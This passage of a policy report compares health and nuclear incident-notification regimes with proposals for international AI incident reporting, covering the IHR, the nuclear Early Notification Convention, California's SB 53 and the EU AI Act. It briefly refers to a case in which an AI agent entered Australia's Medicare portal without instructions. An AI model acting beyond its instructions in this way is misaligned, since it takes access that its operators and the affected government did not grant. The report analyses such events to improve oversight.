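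Canada also gives most of the work to one agency. The Public Health Agency of Canada has been the focal point since 2005 and coordinates the country's implementation of the Regulations, according to its *Canada's International Health Regulations*. The agency connects Canadian health authorities with the WHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, and other countries.

The United States set up its focal point in 2007 and divided it into three parts. *International Health Regulations (IHR)*, a Department of Health and Human Services page last reviewed in November 2024, describes them. An operations centre monitors the contact line around the clock. A programme office coordinates assessments across the federal government and prepares notifications. A senior official, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, authorises each formal message. This division means that the duty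 officer does not need to understand virology, scientists do not have to make the political decision, and everyone knows in advance who must sign the message.

The American route was less uniform below the federal level. *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* reports a 2009 survey that 47 of 51 eligible jurisdictions answered. More than 90% required doctors or laboratories to report suspected cases of the four automatically notifiable diseases within 24 hours. For other unusual events, 80% used some form of risk assessment to decide whether to tell the CDC, but only 25% used the WHO's algorithm and 28% had their own. Reporting rules were therefore nearly uniform for the listed diseases, but the tests for events that required judgement varied from state to state. Reporting of AI incidents could become similarly inconsistent if California,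 New York and Illinois each decided for itself which reports to send to Washington.

### The United States leaves the WHO

The American arrangement may no longer work as the HHS page describes. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025, and the government declared it complete on 22 January 2026. The government has ended all funding, recalled its staff and left the organisation's committees and working groups, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*. AABB's *US Completes Withdrawal From WHO* (2026) reports that HHS said it would deal with the WHO only as needed to finish withdrawing.

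A state can be bound by the Regulations without belonging to the WHO. The US government rejected the 2024 amendments on 18 July 2025, in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). The rejection alone would have left the older text in force, and the WHO still received news of the H5N5 case four months later. But the administration has since stated that the Regulations will no longer bind the United States at all, according to a regularly updated overview by the health policy organisation KFF, *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025).

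Lawyers dispute whether the United States' exit from the WHO is valid. When Congress authorised membership in 1948, it made payment of outstanding dues a condition of withdrawal, and the United States has not paid. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that the treaty's official keeper still listed the country as a party, and that a report by the WHO's director-general found no general right to leave. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* reports that WHO member states have since agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remains unpaid. This suggests that the country has not clearly left, since a former member would have no voting rights to suspend.

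Other countries can no longer count on the American focal point to report through the WHO. According to KFF, the administration is exploring bilateral agreements to get outbreak information and has considered building its own global detection system, while some US states want to work with the WHO directly. This is a warning for anyone who would copy the health model for AI, because the country where the largest AI developers are based has turned away from a shared international channel it helped build and prefers to deal with governments individually.

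### An office that can communicate but not command

Packer and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on what hinders focal points. In October and November 2019 they invited all 196 focal points to complete an online survey and received 121 replies, 16 of them partial. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combines 105 of the survey responses with 25 in-depth interviews. The two papers come from one project and share most of their authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

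Over 35% of respondents said that officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications to the WHO, and 41% said a lack of authority affected how promptly they notified. Only 55% thought that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to work with them. The respondents' own knowledge was not the main problem, since 96% believed they had the expertise to discuss a notifiable event with the WHO and nearly all knew whom to contact.

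In the interviews, focal points said that, as part of clearance, other ministries checked the accuracy of the focal points' documents and weighed the damage a notification might do. Many of the officials in those ministries did not know the Regulations. So people who knew less about the disease and had more reason to worry about trade were reopening an assessment that health specialists had already made.

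In the survey, 53% of focal points said that timely notification was affected by concern about how the WHO would use their information, for example by passing it to other countries. Confidentiality was a concern for 45%, the country's image for 40%, and tourism or trade for 33%. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that states were deliberately breaking the rules, but their respondents worked for the governments in question and had little reason to admit it.

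Focal points themselves reported substantial delays in notifying the WHO, which they must do within 24 hours of finding an event notifiable. Some 69% said they usually took 24 to 48 hours, and another 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. Packer and colleagues caution that respondents may have given the answers they thought they should, and that the 38% of focal points that did not reply may differ from the rest. Both problems would probably make the actual delays worse than the survey suggests.

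Packer and colleagues note that others had reported the need for clearance almost a decade earlier, and that a committee reviewing the Regulations had already identified the focal points' insufficient capacity and authority as a key obstacle.

Some offices are also hard to reach. In the 2019 survey, over 10% of respondents said their country had no system to keep the focal point accessible at all times. The WHO's Western Pacific office has tested this by simulating an emergency almost every year since 2008. Up to 2024, it reached an average of 99% of participating countries and areas by email but only 64% by telephone. An email is little use at night if nobody is there to read it, as Services Australia found.

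The same drills suggest that focal points do worse outside their usual field. Every participant supplied information for the WHO's secure site in 2022, when the simulated emergency was a new influenza, but 42% did in 2023, when it was a radiological event. Wilson and colleagues' interviewees also found the WHO's training materials less useful for chemical, radiation and nuclear emergencies. Staff turnover makes such gaps harder to close. The WHO estimates that about 20% of the officials primarily responsible for focal points change each year.

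Governments responded to focal points' limited authority in the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR), which took effect in September 2025 for most states. Each state must now also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its government's work under the Regulations. The reasoning goes back to a committee that reviewed the system during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its chair told the WHO's board in January 2021 that focal points' limited authority and status often delayed notification, according to Packer and colleagues. The committee also found that carrying out the Regulations required work beyond the focal point's narrow mandate, such as getting ministries to prepare for emergencies together.

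The amendments add an authority because an office can handle communications well and still be unable to make a trade or agriculture ministry cooperate. Notifications still go through the existing focal point. The nuclear notification system also separates the contact role from the authority role. For the health roles, states may use "one or two entities", and the United Kingdom has placed both roles in UKHSA. Canada rejected the amendments, apparently because it needed parliamentary approval first, although its public health agency already did both jobs.

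Under the amended text, states are to adjust their laws or administrative arrangements as appropriate. The new authority has a coordinating role, but the text does not explicitly allow it to overrule a ministry that objects to a notification. Britain still requires the health department's sign-off. The surveys all predate the amendment, so they cannot show whether it has made notifications faster.

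A state can shorten disputes between ministries over outbreak reports without waiting for a new institution. Wilson and colleagues suggest that WHO share examples of agreements between ministries, memoranda of understanding and laws that have helped focal points do their work. WHO's *IHR Coordination, National IHR Focal Point Functions and Advocacy*, a set of benchmarks, puts an office without legal authority at the lowest of five levels. To reach the higher levels, a country has to define what triggers a notification, give the office a legal mandate, and test its procedures regularly. Ministries can then settle who must approve a message, and how quickly, before an outbreak occurs.

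### What carries over to AI

An AI contact point could copy the staffed line, the single route for regional reports and the named official who authorises a message. It could also copy the automatic list, if officials could recognise each item without long testing. "Our model entered a foreign government's computer system without instructions to do so" would qualify, because the developer's own report would establish it. OpenAI's security team knew this about the Medicare portal by 12 August. A claim that a model could help someone build a weapon would need an assessment first.

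Annex 2's tolerance of false alarms is harder to copy. A health ministry can send a doubtful report because the WHO has its own specialists, who examine it before deciding what to tell other countries. No international body does this for AI, so an outward notification about a model would go straight to foreign governments, many of which could not check it. If almost two thirds of these warnings proved unfounded, as with the historical events that Annex 2 flagged, the recipients would soon stop acting on them. The assessing agency would have to either be more selective than a health ministry, and so miss more real dangers, or state how sure it was and ask recipients to treat early warnings as provisional.

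An international body for AI could also question governments that stay silent, but none exists. The WHO can ask a focal point about a rumour and can tell other states if the government refuses its help. A foreign AI agency can ask too, but it can only complain if refused. Friendly governments may answer each other anyway, but a small state with no special relationship to the developer's home country has no organisation to ask on its behalf.

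Health officials also have the advantage of laboratory tests. It took five days to establish that the American patient had H5N5, and any well-equipped laboratory with a sample could have repeated the work. There is no such standard test for a dangerous ability in an AI model. The result depends on the tools and effort that testers give the model, and the developer usually controls access to it. AI incidents are more like outbreaks, although the developer may hold the most important records, as OpenAI did in the Australian case.

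The main obligation in the Regulations falls on the state where the event occurs, which usually has the patients, the samples and the doctors. The break-in at the Medicare portal occurred in Australia, but the evidence was in California. Under the same rule, Australia would have had to warn the world about a break-in it did not know had happened. Some outbreaks also have no obvious home state. In May 2026 the WHO issued an alert about a hantavirus cluster linked to a cruise ship, which ESCMID's *Epi Alert 05 May 2026* (2026) listed under "international waters". States must also tell the WHO about dangers they believe exist outside their own territory. For AI, that secondary duty would have to become the main one, so that the government that can question the developer sends the warning, wherever the damage occurred.

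## How nuclear regulators and warning points divide the work of notification

For nuclear accidents, the main duty to warn already falls on the government with authority over the source, wherever the damage occurs. Governments agreed to this after Chernobyl in April 1986, which the Soviet Union announced only after a Swedish power station more than a thousand kilometres away detected the fallout. The *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), in the United Nations Treaty Series, took effect that October, a month after its adoption. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties, and Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

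States can send their warnings directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body in Vienna.

### What a state must report

Article 1 covers accidents at the facilities of a state, or of people and companies "under its jurisdiction or control". It lists reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport and several uses of radioactive materials. A state must notify others if radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". A government may therefore have to warn its neighbours before any material has escaped. Article 3 makes notification optional for accidents outside this definition.

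The definition would suit many AI incident reports, since a company whose agent breaks into a foreign computer is under its home state's jurisdiction. But it would not suit a capability report, because it requires an accident. If a reactor has a dangerous flaw but is running normally, there has been no accident, so the Convention doesn't require its government to tell anyone abroad. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model it keeps in-house is in much the same position.

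Article 2 splits the warning into two messages. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected, giving the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. It must then "promptly" send whatever it has of a longer list in Article 5:

- the facility involved, and the "assumed or established" cause
- how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release
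- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- radiation measurements, and the predicted behaviour of the release
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

The state needs to report only the data it has at the time, but must add to it at suitable intervals until the emergency ends. Under a rule modelled on Article 2, OpenAI could not have waited for a full account before warning about the Medicare portal. It would have had to report the time, place and nature of the event first, and could have sent a cause later, marked as assumed.

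The Convention is less specific than the health rules about when a state must warn others. It sets no deadline in hours and has no equivalent of the four questions that health officials answer to decide whether to notify. The government that had the accident judges for itself whether the release could matter to other states. The IAEA must immediately pass a notification on to other states and supply the details to those that ask, but Article 4 gives it no power to question a government that has sent nothing. An affected state can ask the notifying state for more information, and the notifying state must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable".

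Under Article 7, each state must tell the IAEA and the other parties who its competent authorities are and which point of contact sends and receives these messages. That point of contact and a focal point inside the IAEA must be available at all times. States must report any change promptly, and the IAEA keeps the list current and distributes it. OpenAI had no such list when it looked for an Australian recipient for its email.

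### Who answers the telephone and who answers the question

Since 1989, the IAEA has maintained a manual, now called the *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication*, that turns these articles into working procedures. It separates three roles that Article 7 mentions only in general terms.

The *national warning point* is an office that is staffed or on call at all hours. It receives messages and immediately passes them to the right people. The *competent authority for domestic emergencies* issues the notification when an accident happens at home, and confirms or corrects information about it when others ask. The *competent authority for emergencies abroad* takes over incoming messages about accidents elsewhere and sends its own government's questions to the IAEA. One body may hold all three roles, and a state with several regulators may name more than one authority.

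Suppose a plant in country A has an accident at night. A's domestic authority sends a notification to the IAEA, which checks that it is genuine and passes it on. In country B, a duty officer at the warning point acknowledges the message and telephones B's authority for foreign emergencies. That authority's specialists want to know whether the release contains iodine, which would affect their advice on milk. Their question goes to A's domestic authority, whose staff are following the accident and can answer it, so the duty officer in B does not need to understand the question.

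In the Medicare case, Services Australia's round-the-clock Cyber Security Operation Centre could have served as a warning point and the AI Safety Institute as the authority for events abroad, but OpenAI sent its email to neither.

### From an American control room to Vienna

In the United States, notification starts with the company that runs the plant. Its staff classify an emergency into one of four levels, in rising order of severity: "notification of unusual events", "alert", "site area emergency" and "general emergency". They base the classification on thresholds called emergency action levels, such as a radiation reading or the loss of a safety system. The company agrees the first set of thresholds with state and local governments, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, must approve them and any later revision of the scheme, according to NRC's *The United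 States of America Tenth National Report*. Any arguments about how serious an event must be for each level therefore take place before an accident.

Once the company declares an emergency, it must tell the state or local authorities and, immediately afterwards, the NRC. The federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, allows at most an hour from the declaration. The company calls the NRC over a dedicated line, the Emergency Notification System. If that line fails, it must use an ordinary telephone or any other method that works. For an alert or anything worse, it must also switch on a data link to the NRC within the hour, so the regulator's engineers do not rely only on the caller's account.

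The call reaches the NRC's Operations Center, whose staff can receive and evaluate reports day and night. The NRC independently assesses the accident and its possible effects outside the plant. It then reports significant accidents to the IAEA and affected countries through the State Department, which the NRC's *Treaties and Conventions* calls the "National Contact Point". FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the federal government's plan for such emergencies, confirms that the State Department leads in notifying foreign governments and the IAEA.

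The IAEA manual does not use the title "National Contact Point." In practice, the State Department sends the message, while the NRC does the technical work of a competent authority for reactor accidents. The five tasks between a report and a warning are divided as follows.

| Task | Who does it for an American reactor accident |
|---|---|
| Receiving | The NRC's Operations Center |
| Judging | The plant operator classifies the emergency, and the NRC assesses it independently |
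| Clearing | The Attorney General, through the FBI, must be consulted before the release of investigative information about a suspected attack |
| Deciding | The Convention makes notification compulsory once its conditions are met, and the NRC identifies significant accidents |
| Sending | The State Department, to the IAEA and affected states |

Canada and Mexico can receive two notifications of the same US emergency. The federal plan has the State Department notify both countries immediately, and the NRC has also agreed with the Canadian and Mexican regulators to notify them promptly of an emergency that could cross the border. The second route connects engineers who already know each other, as the NRC meets its Canadian counterpart at least once a year. However, the two messages could differ, which is one reason to practise. The NRC rehearses emergency communications with both neighbours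 during its own drills and takes part in the IAEA's exercises for testing the Convention.

The agency that assesses an incident depends on the source of the radiation. NASA coordinates the response if one of its spacecraft releases radioactive material, and the Environmental Protection Agency coordinates it for many unlicensed or unidentified sources. The State Department leads foreign notification in each case. A single sender can therefore serve several assessing agencies, and foreign governments don't need to know which one is responsible for a satellite.

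The nuclear system has also dealt with the problem of regulation by individual U.S. states. According to FEMA, the NRC has handed part of its authority over certain radioactive materials to 39 states, through agreements that the governor and the NRC's chairman sign. The NRC still coordinates the federal response to an incident at a facility licensed by one of those states. A state official who receives a report can therefore call the NRC, which knows how to reach the State Department.

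Britain faces a related difficulty because any of several agencies may hear of an incident first. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Memorandum of Understanding* with six health, safety and environmental bodies and a government department sets a common threshold. An incident is reportable to the IAEA if it reaches level 2 on the seven-level international scale or attracts international public interest. The second condition covers events that are not very dangerous but that foreign governments will ask about. The Hugging Face breach would have met a similar condition, although it fell below California's threshold for harm.

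### What the plant operator must report

Plant operators must tell the NRC about far more than the accidents that the Convention covers. The American rule also requires telephone reports of many events that are not emergencies:

| Time limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| One hour | An authorised departure from the plant's technical specifications |
| Four hours | A shutdown that those specifications require; an event affecting health, safety or the environment for which the company plans a news release or informs another government agency |
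| Eight hours | Serious damage to the plant's main safety barriers; an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety; anything that could have prevented a vital safety system from working |

The eight-hour list includes near misses and newly discovered design flaws, which resemble capability reports and near misses in AI. The NRC learns of them the same day, even though other countries may never need to know. Because operators must report more to the regulator than the country must report abroad, the regulator has to pick out the few reports that matter to other countries. It can do this because its staff understand reactors.

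Broad reporting rules produce reports that regulators don't need, and the NRC has narrowed its own. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended the rules to reduce or eliminate reports of events with little or no safety significance. The NRC had received such reports for years, which gave it some basis for deciding which ones it could do without. AI regulators have no comparable record yet. A newer set of reactor rules in the eCFR still uses the one-, four- and eight-hour categories.

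Two parts of the American rule are relevant to what went wrong in Australia. An operator must report a listed event that it discovers up to three years after it happened, so one that finds an old problem in its records, as OpenAI did, has to call the regulator. The rule also requires a four-hour report on planned news releases, which would have eased the Australian government's worry about a surprise announcement.

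After the first call, the operator must keep an open line to the NRC if asked. It must also immediately report the results of its later assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so it cannot withhold an observation because it lacks an explanation. This may be the most useful clause to copy for AI developers, whose staff often cannot say why a model did something.

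The nuclear rule works partly because the NRC tests it. Every operating plant must hold a full exercise with state and local authorities every two years. NRC inspectors watch and give the highest priority to mistakes in classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, estimating doses and recommending protective action. Over an eight-year cycle, the scenarios must include an attack, a fast-moving accident and one with little or no radioactive release, so staff cannot assume that every drill ends in a general emergency.

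### ECURIE and Euratom

European states belong to a second system, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE). Its legal basis is Decision 87/600/Euratom, which the EU's Council of ministers adopted in 1987. When a member state decides to take widespread measures to protect its public from a radiological emergency, it must immediately notify the European Commission and the member states likely to be affected, and give its reasons. The Commission forwards the information to all the other member states. States that receive it must report back on the measures they take and the radioactivity levels they record. Some neighbouring countries, including Switzerland, also take part.

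A government's decision to protect its own citizens is enough to trigger the duty. The government does not have to estimate whether its accident could be significant abroad, as it would under the Convention, and it can hardly deny knowing about its own decision. The duty also covers a state that takes protective measures after detecting abnormal radioactivity from elsewhere, so a downwind country may have to send a warning before the country with the accident does.

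An AI rule could use this trigger, under which a government that tells its own ministries or power companies to defend themselves against a particular model would have to tell its partners too. The rule would cover cases where officials already believe the danger is real, and it would need no agreed test of the model. It would not cover dangers that the government had not yet acted on, and some governments might act more slowly at home to avoid an announcement.

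The EU's nuclear community, Euratom, is also a party to the Convention in its own right. It joined in 2006 under Article 12, which admits international organisations that states have given authority over the treaty's subject. Such an organisation has a party's rights and duties within that authority. It must declare how far its authority extends, and it gets no vote in addition to those of its member states.

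A French reactor accident could therefore create duties for France under both the Convention and ECURIE, and also for the Commission. The duplication is deliberate, since France has the plant and the inspectors while the Commission has a channel to every member. For AI, the Commission's own AI Office receives the developers' reports, so the EU is a more plausible first sender than it is for reactors.

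### Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power station tested how the system works when nobody knows what is happening. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the station's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Japan's nuclear regulator was in contact with the IAEA the same day. The right offices were using the notification channel, and no one disputed that the accident was notifiable.

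The messages could contain only limited information because the operators, without power, had lost many of the instruments that measured the state of the reactors. Information also had to pass from the plant through the company and the Japanese government before it reached the IAEA in Vienna. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo about a week after the earthquake to ask for faster and more detailed reports. Japan first rated the accident at level 4 on the international scale, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April.

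Other governments could not wait a month. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to leave an area within 50 miles (80 km) of the plant, although Japan had ordered evacuation only to 20 km. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress the same day that the pool holding used fuel at reactor 4 had lost all its water. Japanese officials disagreed, and later inspections showed that the fuel had remained covered. The NRC was wrong on a point that affected its advice, even though it was among the world's most expert regulators and had staff in Tokyo.

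Splitting the duty desk from the specialists does not prevent this, because it speeds up messages without improving the evidence behind them. The Convention allows senders to report assumed causes and send updates later, which helps if they label their guesses. In September 2011, IAEA member states adopted an action plan that expanded the role of the agency's staff from relaying information in an emergency to also analysing it and explaining how the emergency might develop. Governments without a regulator like the NRC had the most to gain from that change.

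Fukushima also led to a dispute about when a state should warn its neighbours. In early April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for more dangerous water. South Korea complained that Japan had not told it beforehand. Under the Convention, it was up to Japan to judge whether the discharge could be significant for other states, and a neighbour's anxiety is not part of that test. Under a British-style condition about international public interest, Japan would have had to notify South Korea.

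### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. The amounts were too small to harm anybody there. No state had sent a notification. The IAEA asked European governments to share their readings and any known source, but none reported a source.

The ruthenium had arrived almost alone, which suggested that it came from a plant that reprocesses used fuel or makes radioactive sources. A reactor accident would also have released iodine, caesium and other substances. France's radiation-protection institute, IRSN, used weather records to trace the ruthenium back from the stations, and concluded in November that the release had probably happened between the Volga and the Ural mountains. In 2019 a large group led by IRSN's Olivier Masson published an analysis in the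 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that identified Russia's Mayak reprocessing complex as the likely source. Russia's weather service had reported raised levels near Mayak, but the state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that its facilities were responsible. No state has acknowledged causing the release.

It isn't clear that anyone broke the Convention. The duty to notify depends on whether a release *could* matter to another state's safety, and a government might argue afterwards that this one did not. IRSN thought that people within a few kilometres of the source might have needed protection. ECURIE would have required notification if the source had been in a participating state and its government had acted to protect those people, but a government that took no such measures would not have had to notify under ECURIE either.

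The affected states lost little by the silence in this case, because they could tell from their instruments what was in the air and that it was safe to breathe. They could also press Russia publicly with evidence that did not come from Russia. The Convention's drafters had foreseen that states might use measurements to deal with an uncooperative neighbour. Under Article 8, if a party has no nuclear activities but borders a state that does and is outside the treaty, it can ask the IAEA to study how to set up a suitable radiation monitoring system.

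### What another state could measure in an AI case

In an AI incident, the log of the computer that an agent entered is the closest equivalent to a radiation monitor's air filter. A government can keep and search the logs of its own systems without anyone's permission. They may show when the agent arrived, what it requested and which addresses it used. An outsider can sometimes also name the developer, as the research lab Transluce showed in Australia. But someone has to be looking for these traces, and no network was collecting them across countries the way radiation monitors were in 2017.

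Finding the source is also harder in some respects with AI agents. Few plants could have released so much ruthenium without other radioactive elements, and investigators could use wind patterns to narrow the search. An agent's traffic can pass through rented computers in several countries, and if a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it. A victim could still copy the IAEA's approach by sending times and addresses from its logs to the few governments that host frontier developers and asking whether any company recognised them. The companies could check these against records of their own runs. Without a duty to answer, though, a developer or its government could respond as Rosatom did.

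Once a model is public, a foreign state can also test it for a dangerous ability. Its specialists can buy access, or download the model if the weights are available. The results will be incomplete if the developer's safeguards block the tests, since those safeguards might fail or be absent in the developer's internal version. The state would still have its own evidence, which it could use to challenge a warning that seemed exaggerated or to question why no warning was sent.

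Other countries have nothing comparable to measure when only the developer uses a model. Satellite pictures of data centres and electricity figures may show that a company is training or running something large, but not whether it can break encryption or attack a power grid. A dangerous ability has no effect across a border until somebody uses it, and by then it is too late for a warning. California receives summaries of assessments of this kind of risk from models in internal use. If a summary describes a danger to another country, that country's government probably cannot find out unless the developer tells it or the officials holding the summary are allowed to pass the information on.

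## Whether the receiving agency may pass a report abroad

California officials have no clear permission to pass such a summary on, even to the federal government. EU officials can send a warning more freely, but they need a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient's country before sharing a developer's secrets.

### California's list of recipients

California's rules are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 reproduced on the legal website CounselStack. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may send incident reports and certain whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". The section doesn't expressly forbid sending reports to foreign governments or international bodies, but a cautious lawyer would treat its list of four permitted recipients as complete.

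The permission does not extend to capability reports, which Cal OES must restrict to "personnel with a specific need to know". Read literally, the section lets Cal OES tell the federal government about a model that has killed people, but gives no such permission for a model that could. The wording does not specify whose personnel, so Cal OES could argue that a federal specialist who has to judge the report needs to know its contents. That argument would be harder to make for a foreign official.

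Before transmitting a report, the sender must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. An official who has considered these risks can still send the report. But the list mostly concerns the risks of sending it. The harm that a recipient could prevent counts only if the official reads "public safety" to include people outside California and the danger of not sending the report.

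SB 53 also exempts both kinds of report from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can ask to see state documents. Exemptions from that Act generally let an agency refuse a request but do not stop it from choosing to share a document.

One clause might require developers to report to foreign authorities directly, rather than through Cal OES. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must quickly tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The clause does not require that authority to be American. If the danger were to a hospital in Toronto, the appropriate authority could be the Toronto police, although California's legislators probably did not mean to require developers to call foreign police forces.

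Other governments may also learn something from Cal OES's yearly report to the Legislature and the Governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Cal OES must anonymise and aggregate the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or US national security. A foreign ministry could therefore learn that an incident had happened, perhaps months earlier, but not which company or country to ask about.

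The statute for the cybersecurity centre that hosts the reporting portal names no foreign partners either. The statute, also on CounselStack, requires the centre to coordinate information with federal, state and local agencies, tribal governments, utilities, universities and others, while preserving business confidentiality. The centre's members include the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, so a federal official who could start an outward notification may already be part of the centre.

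By 1 January 2027, the centre must write a new playbook for sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. Threat data shared under the playbook falls under a much tighter rule and may go only to approved state employees and contractors, "notwithstanding any other law". SB 53 reports arrive by a different route, so the rule should not apply to them. But if a developer sent the same data both ways, Cal OES would have to keep track of which copy it was passing to Washington.

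Developers may eventually report to the federal government instead of California. Cal OES can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow that rule instead, even if it does not require a report to California. The federal government would receive the report directly and could decide for itself whether to warn another country. In November, the Governor of California announced proposals that would strengthen the state's own system, but none of them concerns sending reports abroad.

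### Europe's exception for warnings

Article 78 of the EU AI Act also makes confidentiality the default. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. Recital 167 gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If a foreign government suffers a similar incident a year later and asks what the AI Office knew, the Office may already have deleted the data.

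Under Article 78(4), the duty of confidentiality does not affect the authorities' rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings, including in the context of cross-border cooperation". A narrow reading of this fits the words better than a broad one that would let the AI Office warn any country. On the narrow reading, the paragraph only preserves powers that come from some other law, and "cross-border" means between EU members, since paragraph 5 deals with all other countries. Even so, Article 78 gives the AI Office no reason to hold back a warning that contains no confidential information.

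Paragraph 5 covers the confidential part. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU on four conditions:

- the exchange is necessary
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a regulatory authority
- the recipient's country has concluded an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality

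The Act does not define "necessary". *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) states that no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident should go beyond national handling. It proposes a common set that each state would apply within its own law.

The condition about regulatory authorities may exclude the office best able to use the information. Schwab and colleagues found that most bodies that evaluate models have no enforcement powers, so a foreign AI safety institute probably does not qualify. The AI Office might have to send the details to a regulator that cannot judge them and hope that the regulator is allowed to pass them on.

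Article 78 does not name any confidentiality arrangements, and it is unclear whether one that covers AI is in place. In November 2024, the Commission signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety with Singapore that provides for exchanging information. It would satisfy paragraph 5 only if it also guaranteed adequate protection for developers' secrets. Medicine regulators have shown that such guarantees are possible. The EU and the United States have had a confidentiality arrangement for medicines since 2003, and in 2017 the American regulator also committed to sharing trade secrets from its inspections of drug makers.

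The EU could negotiate for AI and other digital products together. The Cyber Resilience Act (text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman), which covers the security of those products, has a clause on countries outside the EU that is almost identical to the AI Act's. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, however, officials may not disclose information from a national authority without that authority's agreement. The AI Act requires consultation at most, so a member state could object to a warning about a model but could not use this rule to block it.

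### Classification, export controls and developers' fears

The federal government is the only recipient outside California on SB 53's list, and within it, security agencies are taking charge of AI incidents. A White House task force gave Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, the job of designing a process for developers to report incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence, produced *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with NIST and CISA. This voluntary guide for developers lists "Notify Government" as the ninth of its ten practices.

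Under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that somebody produces for it. A company's report therefore does not become secret just because an intelligence agency reads it. Officials can still classify the agency's own analysis, which a foreign government needs in order to judge whether the report is right. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is an exception, because American law treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A capability report that quoted a model's answers on the subject could therefore contain secrets before any official had opened it.

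Governments share classified material mainly with states that have agreed to protect it. The EU has had such security agreements with the United States since 2007 and Australia since 2010. A country without one would have to wait for somebody to write an unclassified version. That version can still carry restrictions, such as the Traffic Light Protocol labels that cybersecurity teams in many countries already use to show how far a recipient may pass a message on. The American guide carries the most open label, TLP:CLEAR. TLP:AMBER lets recipients share a message within their organisation and with clients who need it. The labels are not legally binding, but nobody needs a security clearance to use them.

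Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods, and an email can count as an export. American and European rules can require a licence for technical information needed to develop certain listed items, including some hacking software. The most common kind of AI warning falls under an exception. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 exporting states, agreed that its controls on hacking technology should not cover the disclosure of vulnerabilities or the response to cyber incidents. A message that tells a foreign agency about a flaw so that it can help fix the flaw should therefore not need a licence. A report on how a model helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen has no obvious exemption.

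Developers also have reasons to resist sharing reports abroad. Before SB 53 passed, three business groups told legislators that Cal OES would have to protect capability reports from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors", according to the California Legislature's Assembly analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They were worried about theft from one state office. If Cal OES or Washington sent copies to several foreign governments, the reports could be stolen from more places, and some of those governments may be funding a rival developer.

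A candid report also explains what failed and what the engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. Once the report is in another country's files, California's public-records exemption no longer protects it. Australia released the Medicare messages within eleven weeks of OpenAI's email.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national hub for AI incident reports. To encourage companies to report, the hub would let only government agencies see sensitive specifications, and the public would get less detail. Confidentiality plausibly encourages reporting, but the proposal relies on reporting systems in fields such as aviation, not on evidence from AI developers. A foreign government would need an intermediate level of access, with enough detail to protect itself but not enough to copy the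 model.

### The argument that secrecy defeats the warning

Critics of the AI Act think it already protects confidential information too strongly. They argue that companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and that the claim alone is often enough to obstruct access or delay enforcement (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). They were writing about regulators' access, and the Commission has since gained the power to fine providers that refuse it information. The objection is more serious when an agency needs to warn another country. If a developer marks every page of a report confidential, officials may have to dispute each claim while the danger continues.

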